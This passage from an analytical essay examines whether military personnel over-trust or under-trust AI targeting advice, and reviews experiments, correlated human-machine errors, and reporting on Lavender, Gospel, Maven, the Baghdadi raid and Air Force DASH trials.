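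Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, and it is sensible to give more weight to a better-tested adviser. But the cadets could judge the adviser only by its description, which was no guide to accuracy in this experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often. An officer who relies on a supplier's account of its testing could make the same mistake.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped the cadets do better, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. The cadets took it at the request of their course director, for a small amount of course credit, and may have tried harder. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

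The researchers adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. None of these predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and civilians remained. This is some evidence against knowledge of AI as the explanation, although the researchers tested for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

### What 3.9 per cent is a share of

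Kahn and colleagues' headline result is that, in the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent of 1,592. The AI was right in about half of these trials, so the rates roughly double if only trials with wrong advice are counted. The researchers' model, which uses only those trials, gives 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

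Even these figures include trials in which the AI agreed with a wrong first answer, so the advice had no correct answer to overturn. If we assume, based loosely on the cadets' practice scores, that three-quarters of first answers were right, excluding these trials raises the rates again.

| Trials counted | Cadets followed wrong advice | Civilians followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
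| Only those with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice after a correct first answer (estimated) | about 10% | about 24% |

Cadets did better than civilians by a similar ratio on every measure, so the choice of measure has little effect on the comparison between groups, but it greatly affects predictions of how many errors a reviewer will miss. A commander who took the 3.9 per cent figure to mean that cadets would let through four of every hundred wrong identifications would underestimate the number by a factor of two or more.

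A more serious problem is that the figure for rejecting correct advice is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians' as algorithm aversion. Since the AI gave correct advice in only about half of all trials, this would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, and the count probably includes trials in which a person was right, the AI agreed, and the person kept the same answer.

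The number of trials supports this explanation. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so about 524 of these trials should have involved AI. The analysis includes 516. Removing the trials in which the AI agreed would have left only about half of the 524.

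The 45 per cent figure therefore does not measure distrust or support the researchers' conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues also caution that someone may keep a first answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

The error analysis also leaves out the harder trials, in which one of the three features was completely hidden. This was reasonable because participants could not have worked out whether the advice was right. But a commander is most likely to want AI when people can't identify the target themselves, and the comparison doesn't show whether the cadets would keep their advantage in those cases.

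### Labels on a video feed

Australian researchers tested advice displayed directly on the video that participants had to judge. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets twelve clips of about 20 seconds each. The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others, and the cadet could shoot or hold fire. Some clips had boxes and correct labels like those of image-recognition software, some had boxes and wrong labels, and the rest had neither.

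The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The object the stranger was carrying often mattered much more. In one series of clips, the researchers' estimates imply that cadets made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only 29 per cent when it was a camera. With blurrier video, the figures were about 82 and 14 per cent. The right decision with a camera was to hold fire, so in most of those cases the cadets shot someone who was not a threat. These percentages come from treating the published estimates as an ordinary logistic model, with the other features of the clips at their average.

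This looks a lot like expectation-driven error, because the researchers had told the cadets that the area was hostile and that civilians there carried weapons. But a camera may also be hard to distinguish from a rifle at that distance. A correct label had the most room to help in these clips, yet it made no detectable difference. In the other series, cadets were right about nine times out of ten whatever the stranger carried, so a label had much less room to improve their accuracy.

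An effect can be too small for an experiment of this size to detect but still matter in war. The margin of error for the clearer camera clips is wide enough that correct labels could have raised the share of right decisions from 29 to about 38 per cent. Dobos and colleagues caution that the result doesn't rule out an effect in real operations.

The researchers' main explanation is that their warning that the labels might be wrong may have led some cadets to ignore the labels altogether. They also suggest that people prefer what they see themselves to second-hand information, particularly when the stakes are high. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every cadet received the warning.

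### A human officer or an AI

The largest military sample produced the clearest evidence against automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

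The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), is slightly more cautious, describing the aversion as reduced. A commenter there who summarised the paper's tables reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If this summary is right, approval of a strike depends partly on who is on duty, regardless of whether the intelligence comes from a person or a machine.

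Shereshevsky uses these findings to challenge the common assumption among legal scholars that officers will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny. He argues that scholars repeat this claim without evidence and overlook research on algorithm aversion. He describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

His criticism is fair, but the finding compares trust in AI with trust in people and doesn't show whether either level of trust was justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approved 80 per cent of the strikes proposed by officers and 70 per cent of those proposed by AI, when the evidence justified only half of each group. They would be averse to AI compared with human advice, but would still approve far too many of its proposals. People can therefore show automation bias even when they rely more on humans.

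### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single difference can explain the results with certainty.

| Experiment | Who decided | Did they answer before seeing the advice? | What they could check it against | How often the advice was wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Yes | Their memory of a brief image | About half the time | Reversed 58–67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
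| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Yes | A partly hidden aircraft | About half the time | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes | A partly hidden aircraft | About half the time | Followed 8.3% of wrong AI advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | No | The video under the labels | In about half of the labelled scenarios | No detectable effect |
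| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No, they judged a proposed strike | A briefing, with more detail in some cases | Compared AI with human sources | Approved fewer strikes on AI information |

People's ability to check the advice probably explains much of the difference in how far they relied on it. Reliance was highest when they could compare the robot's answer only with a fading memory, lower when they could see most of an aircraft, and undetectable when the evidence was playing on the screen. People who were more confident in their own answers also relied less on the advice. In the laboratory version of the drone experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the nine-country survey, people with a perfect practice score changed 18 per cent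 of their answers on AI advice, while those who had got every practice question wrong changed more than 25 per cent.

Military background may matter too, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The groups with military training relied less on AI than the civilians did, but they also mostly had evidence that was easier to check. Only the West Point experiment compared military and civilian participants on the same task, but that comparison also involved the other differences described above.

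Whether people answer before or after seeing the software's proposal should also affect how much they rely on it. Those who answer first have to look at the evidence, and then have a view of their own to defend. Real targeting software usually nominates a target first, and a person then approves or rejects it, so the three experiments that asked for a first answer may understate how much people would rely on such software. The Israeli experiments are closer to the real sequence and found aversion, so seeing the proposal first does not always lead people to defer to it.

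The prospect of killing civilians seems to make people more careful. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to trust AI when collateral damage was high, and the civilian participants in the drone experiment were more reluctant to change their minds when they had identified civilians. The aircraft task, by contrast, had no bystanders. This caution is reassuring, but it depends on people knowing that civilians are there. If the software overlooks a clinic, the officer will see a low estimate of collateral damage and have less reason to be careful.

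More detail could reduce aversion by letting participants see the intercept and the image behind a recommendation, which helps them judge it. Shereshevsky and his co-authors interpret their result this way. But a detailed case may also persuade people to approve a wrong recommendation. Approval rates would rise either way, so a test of explanations has to measure whether people still reject bad strikes.

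Finally, the advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, which is much worse than anything an armed force would knowingly use. Participants could not discover this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. The experiments therefore measure how people react to an unfamiliar adviser. The kind of complacency that grows as a system proves reliable could not have developed.

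### Too much trust or too little?

Shereshevsky's side of the dispute can cite three military samples in which people did not simply defer to AI, while the other side can cite reports from actual operations. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, describes reports that some Israeli operators approved targets in as little as 20 seconds when using Lavender, a system that identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza war. The reader wondered whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching.

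Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, a quick approval could reflect an order about how much certainty was enough, rather than an operator's excessive trust in the machine. That would not make the targets more accurate or the people near them safer.

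The experiments are weaker evidence that soldiers trust AI too little than they first appear. The Australian cadets ignored correct labels and shot people who were holding cameras, but the labels were wrong as often as they were right, so ignoring all of them was a sensible policy. The same goes for the West Point cadets who kept their first answers. To show that soldiers trust AI too little, researchers would need to give them a system that is clearly better than they are, along with good evidence of its accuracy, and see whether they still refuse its advice.

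The military samples show that at least some soldiers will reject an AI recommendation when they have time to think, evidence to look at and a reason to worry about civilians, though they may have none of these in a targeting cell.

### Situations nobody has tested

None of the five experiments measured omission errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The Australian clips without labels don't measure them either, because a screen with no labels is different from one on which the software has marked several objects and missed the important one.

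The participants also had no chance to get used to a reliable system. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to providing one. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months of a course working with an adviser, either a talking robot or a human, that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in simulated operations. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot moved towards its recommendation, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

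Some of the cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group with the robot changed its answers just as often. Soldiers' stated views of AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they respond to its advice. The influence was also easy to reverse, since 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some people may have changed their answers merely because someone asked again. The experiment also cannot measure whether months of accurate advice make people stop checking it, because a choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives has no factually correct answer.

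Participants in these experiments were not in danger and did not face a long queue of targets. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful. Participants made ten or twelve decisions in the aircraft and video experiments, and twelve in the drone experiment. Shereshevsky estimates that an AI system could produce fifty targets a day, while a human-led process might find a hundred in a year. An officer who considers the twelfth case carefully may give less attention to the fiftieth, especially after weeks of this workload.

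Participants also decided alone. In a real command, a senior officer may have ordered the software's use, and colleagues may already have acted on its output. An analyst who rejects that output then has to disagree with them too. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation can instruct personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organisation is at fault and not the operator. They propose laboratory experiments with whole teams to test this. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked under such procedures, and testing crew members individually outside the Army might have found nothing wrong with their judgement.

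## How human and machine errors reinforce each other

The experiments with cadets and civilians measured how often people follow wrong advice. A commander who relies on human approval also needs to know how often the person and the software are wrong about the same target. Each can catch most of the other's mistakes if they occur on different targets, but the second check adds almost nothing if both make the same mistakes.

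### When two checks are worth little more than one

Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 10 per cent of the non-targets it examines, an analyst also wrongly passes 10 per cent, and a strike needs both to agree. The chance that both wrongly pass the same non-target is

e1·e2 + r·√(e1(1−e1)·e2(1−e2))

where e1 and e2 are the two error rates and r is the correlation of their errors. If r is 0, a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is also mistaken. If r is 1, they always err together. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. The first term is the chance that both err by coincidence, and the second is the extra chance that comes from their tendency to err on the same cases.

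| Correlation (r) | Non-targets that pass both checks | Out of 1,000 non-targets | Share of the classifier's mistakes that the analyst catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0% |

The analyst's own error rate is 10 per cent in every row, so an armed force that tests its analysts and its classifier separately will get the same two figures whether review removes nine-tenths of the classifier's mistakes or none. To measure how many review removes, it has to test the analysts on the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

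When the classifier and the analyst have different error rates, even a moderate correlation (r) between their errors can make the analyst's check useless. If the classifier wrongly passes 2 per cent of non-targets and the analyst 10 per cent, r cannot exceed about 0.43, and at that value the analyst approves all of the classifier's mistakes.

Shared data are one cause of correlated errors. Suppose the database wrongly lists 5 per cent of non-targets as military, and both the classifier and the analyst believe it. Independent mistakes bring each one's error rate to 10 per cent. They then both misjudge the same non-target in about 5.3 per cent of cases, a correlation (r) of 0.47. A more careful analyst who still trusts the database can lower that joint error rate by at most 0.3 points, to 5 per cent.

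Israel's Gospel software (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers, shows how this could happen. The Washington Post reports that it searches "the pool", a database that Israel built to hold all its military intelligence. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) aim for a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match is strong evidence if the analyst worked separately and used different intelligence, but much weaker if both relied on the same misunderstood phone call.

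An internal audit found that some of Israel's language software missed key Arabic slang, according to The Washington Post. The intelligence unit responsible had cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers, so it had fewer people who could notice these errors. Reports to senior commanders also did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who received two reports in agreement could not tell whether they were independent.

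Gospel also combines estimates from many other algorithms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that systems chained together like this pass their flaws on to one another. An analyst at the end of the chain may see several scores that agree because they all depend on one early mistake.

### The label as a starting point

An analyst who has separate evidence may still interpret it in light of the machine's label. One person familiar with Israeli targeting told The Washington Post, "You start with Lavender, and then you do the intelligence work." Lavender is software that scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. A person's score can rise if they often change phone numbers or addresses, or share a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

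An analyst who opens the file of a man with a high score may notice that the man keeps changing phones and become more certain that he is a militant. But the score already took the phone changes into account, so the analyst has counted the same fact twice, much as in the Vincennes calculation.

The display can also hide the evidence that an analyst needs to correct the software. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, describes an early example in her interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). Maven's users had to decide whether the software should mark a person with an open box or a solid blob. A blob could cover whatever the person had on their shoulder, whether a weapon or something harmless.

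Researchers have measured how much a machine's answer influences people in simulated targeting, and one experiment gives a rough value for r. In the laboratory version of the drone task by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot disagreed with participants at random, so their first answers were uncorrelated with its mistakes. If we assume that participants kept every answer the robot confirmed, the published averages imply that the correlation rose to about 0.6 after they heard the robot's answer.

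That figure is probably near the high end, because participants could not look at the evidence again. The Australian cadets who watched labelled video showed no detectable tendency to follow the labels. Nobody has published a value of r for a working targeting cell.

### Advice that fits what the reviewer believes

People may also accept advice only when it agrees with what they already think. Public-administration researchers call this selective adherence. It differs from automation bias because the person does not generally defer to the machine.

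In one Dutch experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They were more likely to follow it, whatever its source, when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later version with civil servants, run soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful.

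*'Just like I thought'* reports a similar result with Dutch police officers who used a mock crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer with good intuition will therefore reject bad advice, but accurate software may fail to correct an officer whose intuition is wrong.

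An invented example shows how selective adherence makes errors overlap. Suppose software wrongly nominates 100 buildings as targets. An analyst approves 80 per cent of the nominations in districts he considers hostile and 10 per cent of those elsewhere. If the wrong nominations are split evenly, he approves 45 of them. If the software is biased towards the same districts and 90 of its mistakes fall there, he approves 73. His approval rates are the same in both cases, but more of the mistakes are now in places where he expects to find targets.

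Selective adherence also complicates the claim that AI would have prevented the Kabul drone strike of 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes a Maven team member who blamed the ten deaths on delays in putting AI on drone video. A label reading "child" might well have helped, because nobody watching had noticed the child. But it would have contradicted a suspicion the strike cell had held for eight hours, and people who follow advice selectively are most likely to dismiss advice that contradicts what they already believe.

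The evidence for selective adherence comes from schools and policing. It is a plausible inference that selective adherence also plays a role in targeting, since analysts often have strong beliefs about which districts or behaviours are hostile.

### Past judgements as training data

Targeting software can also learn reviewers' errors during training. A former Israeli military official told The Washington Post that the thinking behind the new targeting systems was to train AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". A system that learns from officers' past decisions will learn some of their mistakes too. Those officers, or others with the same training, may then find its wrong recommendations convincing.

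Human and machine errors can continue to reinforce each other after the software enters service. Suppose it makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 45 of the wrong ones and approve the other 955 nominations, including 55 wrong ones. If the developers treat approval as proof that a nomination was right, they will retrain the model on 55 wrong nominations labelled as correct. They will also record an error rate of 4.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

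Suppose the software makes 100 wrong nominations in every 1,000, and an error is recorded only when a reviewer rejects a nomination. If reviewers later become more trusting and reject only ten of the wrong nominations, they approve the other 90, and the recorded error rate falls to 1 per cent. The software then appears to have improved, although it makes as many mistakes as before, and this gives reviewers another reason to trust it.

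Feedback can improve a system if someone establishes what each strike hit. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that armies should return these findings to their models, because without them a model will repeat its errors and may get worse as conditions change. RUSI found no indication that the IDF was doing this. It also cites a claim by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the army had stopped assessing strikes on junior militants. On this account, the risk in Gaza was that the software received no corrections, not that it learned from false ones.

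More models are now trained on data from war. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *What is the kill chain* that over 100 Ukrainian companies can train military AI on real-world data through a government-backed platform. The value of those data depends on who labelled them and whether anyone checked the labels.

No public study has measured how false labels from past strikes affect later targeting. The concern comes mainly from predictive policing, where software sends patrols to a district, the patrols record more crime there, and the new records bring more patrols.

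### The van near Baghdadi's compound

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

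The attack killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the only survivor, lost his right hand. He says all three worked at an olive press and his friends were driving him home. The cousins' relatives told NPR (2020) that the two men ran a van service and were not combatants.

The Pentagon rejected this account. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent". Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* describes a 14-page military review that concluded the raid had harmed no civilians.

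NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives the fullest public record of the decision, using a redacted copy of that review. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van kept moving and the aircraft attacked.

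If Barakat's account is right, this was probably an expectation-driven error. The troops had just fought at that intersection and had good reason to expect more fighters. They took the driver's failure to stop as evidence of hostility, the same mistake the Vincennes crew made with an airliner's silence.

The van case is harder to call automation bias, because the software reportedly detected a vehicle and there was one. None of these accounts describes the software as labelling the van hostile. Manson's reporting is the source for Maven's role, and NPR's description of the military review does not mention AI. It is also unclear whether the detection changed the outcome, because troops that close might have noticed the van anyway.

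Software that only detects vehicles can still increase the harm caused by human expectations. If it doubles the number of civilian vehicles that troops notice near a battle, and they mistake the same share for threats, they will attack twice as many. Detecting fewer vehicles is not clearly safer, because an unnoticed one might be carrying a bomb towards the troops.

After the strike, the military took more ambiguous evidence as confirmation. A pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, which would suggest that the van carried weapons, but the review could not establish what had exploded. The military made a similar claim after the Kabul strike and later admitted it was wrong. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants. Central Command later told NPR that it had no record of such an annex.

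Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review examined whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, but did not properly assess whether they had misidentified civilians. A strike can be reasonable and still hit the wrong people, and if its file were marked "combatants" and used to train a model, the mistake would be counted as a success. There is no public evidence that anyone trained Maven on this strike.

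The Pentagon later opened another review, which NPR (2024) reported was under way nearly five years after the raid. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

### Lavender and the errors commanders accepted

The most serious allegations about human review of AI targeting concern Lavender. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 that the Israeli army had approved the use of Lavender's lists early in the Gaza war without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

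The IDF disputed this description, saying that the data were only advisory and that people still made the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It did not deny that Lavender existed (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*). The IDF also told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that its tools had made the process more accurate. However, an officer can sign off after 20 seconds, so the requirement does not show how carefully anyone checked.

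The 10 per cent figure appears to be the share of the people Lavender marked who were not militants. Nover cites a report of 37,000 potential targets, so about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. The formula above uses a different rate, the share of all non-targets that the software wrongly passes. That rate would be about 0.2 per cent, which sounds much safer but describes the same 3,700 people as a share of a population of roughly two million.

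Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these mistakes, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass. The check is so weak that it approves almost everyone, so its failure has little to do with correlation between human and machine errors. Soldiers also used facial recognition to match people in their homes with photographs in Lavender's database. The Washington Post reports that the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active militants, which even a perfect match could not show.

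Later reporting focuses more on the rules commanders set. The Washington Post found that reviews took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but it required only one once the war began. At times soldiers needed to confirm only that the target was a man. These accounts may describe different units or periods, so the 20-second figure may not be the normal length of a review.

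If the army knew the error rate and chose to attack anyway, it was accepting the system's mistakes rather than showing automation bias. The threshold calculation for the airliner also applies to this choice. If 90 per cent of the people on a list are militants, those nearest the cut-off must be less likely than that to be militants. A commander who accepts the whole list is therefore treating the killing of a wrongly marked person as less than nine times as bad as failing to attack a militant. Training analysts to be more sceptical would not change that judgement.

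Even when the software identifies the target correctly, the number of civilian deaths depends partly on how many bystanders commanders are willing to kill. A former IDF legal adviser told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, says it rose to about 15 civilians for a low-level militant in the Gaza war. The IDF says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. According to the RUSI commentary on Gospel, most of the civilian harm from air strikes was "intentional and accounted for". If so, neither misidentification nor automation bias explains most of the deaths.

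Automation bias is a more plausible explanation where soldiers did less checking than even the relaxed rules required. The Washington Post reports that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. RUSI attributes the hurried reviews to automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give officers a list compiled by people, with the same known error rate and deadline, and see whether they checked it more carefully. Nobody has published such a test. Participants in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were averse to AI, which is some evidence against automation bias as the main cause, though they did not work under wartime pressure.

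The senior commanders who did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm could hardly have trusted it on the grounds that a machine produced it. If they trusted it too much, the fault was in reports that obscured where the intelligence came from.

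## Error rates in the field and under time pressure

No armed force publishes how often its targeting cells misidentify what they strike. The closest evidence comes from timed laboratory tasks, a few military tests and exercises, and counts of civilians killed before and after forces adopted targeting software.

### Deciding against the clock

People in a hurry generally follow automated advice more often, partly because their own answers get worse. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair appeared for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's decision, and answered again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

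| Viewing time | Changed their answer | Final accuracy | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

After a two-second look, people's first answers were less accurate, so their answers differed from the system's more often. With more occasions to change their minds, they could have done so more often without becoming more deferential. The last column suggests that hurried people may also accept more of the system's mistakes, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the difference could be due to chance.

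At every speed, the participants did much worse than the system would have done alone. The published counts imply that they gave way in roughly half the cases in which it rightly contradicted them, and in about 40 per cent of those in which it wrongly did. They could hardly tell its good corrections from its bad ones. (The photographs had disappeared by then, so they had only their memory to check against, like the participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues.)

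The timing of the advice also seems to matter. In two luggage-screening experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. The shorter time made them less accurate when they had no software or saw its advice before inspecting the X-ray, but it did not measurably reduce accuracy when they saw the advice afterward.

People also tend to overlook more when they are hurried. In another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. For an analyst looking for signs of civilians near a target, the equivalent of a miss would be failing to notice a clinic next door.

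Relying more on the software can improve decisions when the software is reliable, but would make them worse when it is not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it did alone, or better.

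A task closer to military work gave a less encouraging result. Participants in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject software's choice of an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. With 12 seconds, they were worse at judging when to accept the advice. Showing them more of the basis for the advice helped, but they still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25.

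People under time pressure may not notice that they are relying more on the software. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment on reading tissue samples in which a measure of agreement with the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Average confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

Higher stakes slow people down but don't necessarily improve their decisions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice than those who didn't, yet they used the advice less well. Time pressure also reduced appropriate use of the advice.

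Fatigue can unexpectedly reduce automation bias. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid, once in the daytime and once after more than 20 hours awake. When short of sleep, they checked the aid more carefully and were less prone to automation bias, but this worsened their performance on side tasks. An analyst at the end of a night shift may have a longer queue of targets and no side task to neglect, so I would not count on tired people being careful in a targeting cell.

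After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy tried to study decisions under conditions closer to combat. Its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, ran through much of the 1990s and put warship teams through simulated air-defence scenarios with ambiguous contacts, heavy workloads and little time. The programme developed team training and a prototype display that set out the evidence for and against a contact being a threat. Such simulations can show whether training or a display improves decisions, but they can't show how often crews misidentify aircraft at sea, because the designers decide how many ambiguous contacts appear and the crew knows it isn't under attack.

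### When the conditions change

Software can lose accuracy abruptly when its input changes. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did so. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Accuracy dropped to about 25 per cent, while the program's stated confidence was 90 per cent.

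Military Times later described this as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with a different sensor, not a deployment. The gap between confidence and accuracy is still alarming. The program's confidence implied odds of 9 to 1 when the actual odds were 1 to 3, a 27-fold overstatement. Requiring 90 per cent certainty would not have protected a commander from this error, because the number on the screen met that threshold.

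Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces often have plenty of imagery from one angle and very little from others, and Chinese or Russian missile launchers are harder to photograph than the pedestrians and streetlights that driverless cars must recognise. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic images, but these may not include the conditions that would cause errors.

Early versions of Maven had the same weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from Katrina Manson's book that put the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

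These figures are old, and machine vision has improved a great deal since. The Pentagon has released no comparable figure for Maven in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement applies to drone video in bad weather.

A single accuracy figure would also leave out how often the software mistakes a civilian object for a target, which matters most to people near a target. Software that finds 60 per cent of tanks might overlook the other 40 per cent or label them as trucks. To estimate wrong strikes, a commander would also need to know how often it labels a tractor as a tank, which cannot be inferred from either of those errors.

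### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more about planning errors than about identification errors. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments compare battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, with prototype software in simulated scenarios.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about a target, a rescue or a resupply | Decisions seven times faster with software | Software errors "on par with human error" |
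| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Accuracy about equal, with some unworkable options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a course of action | Under a minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, and 48% of people's |

AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the software in the first experiment took about a week to code. Matching people's error rate is impressive for software written that quickly, but the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did, so an equal error rate would mean more than twice as many errors.

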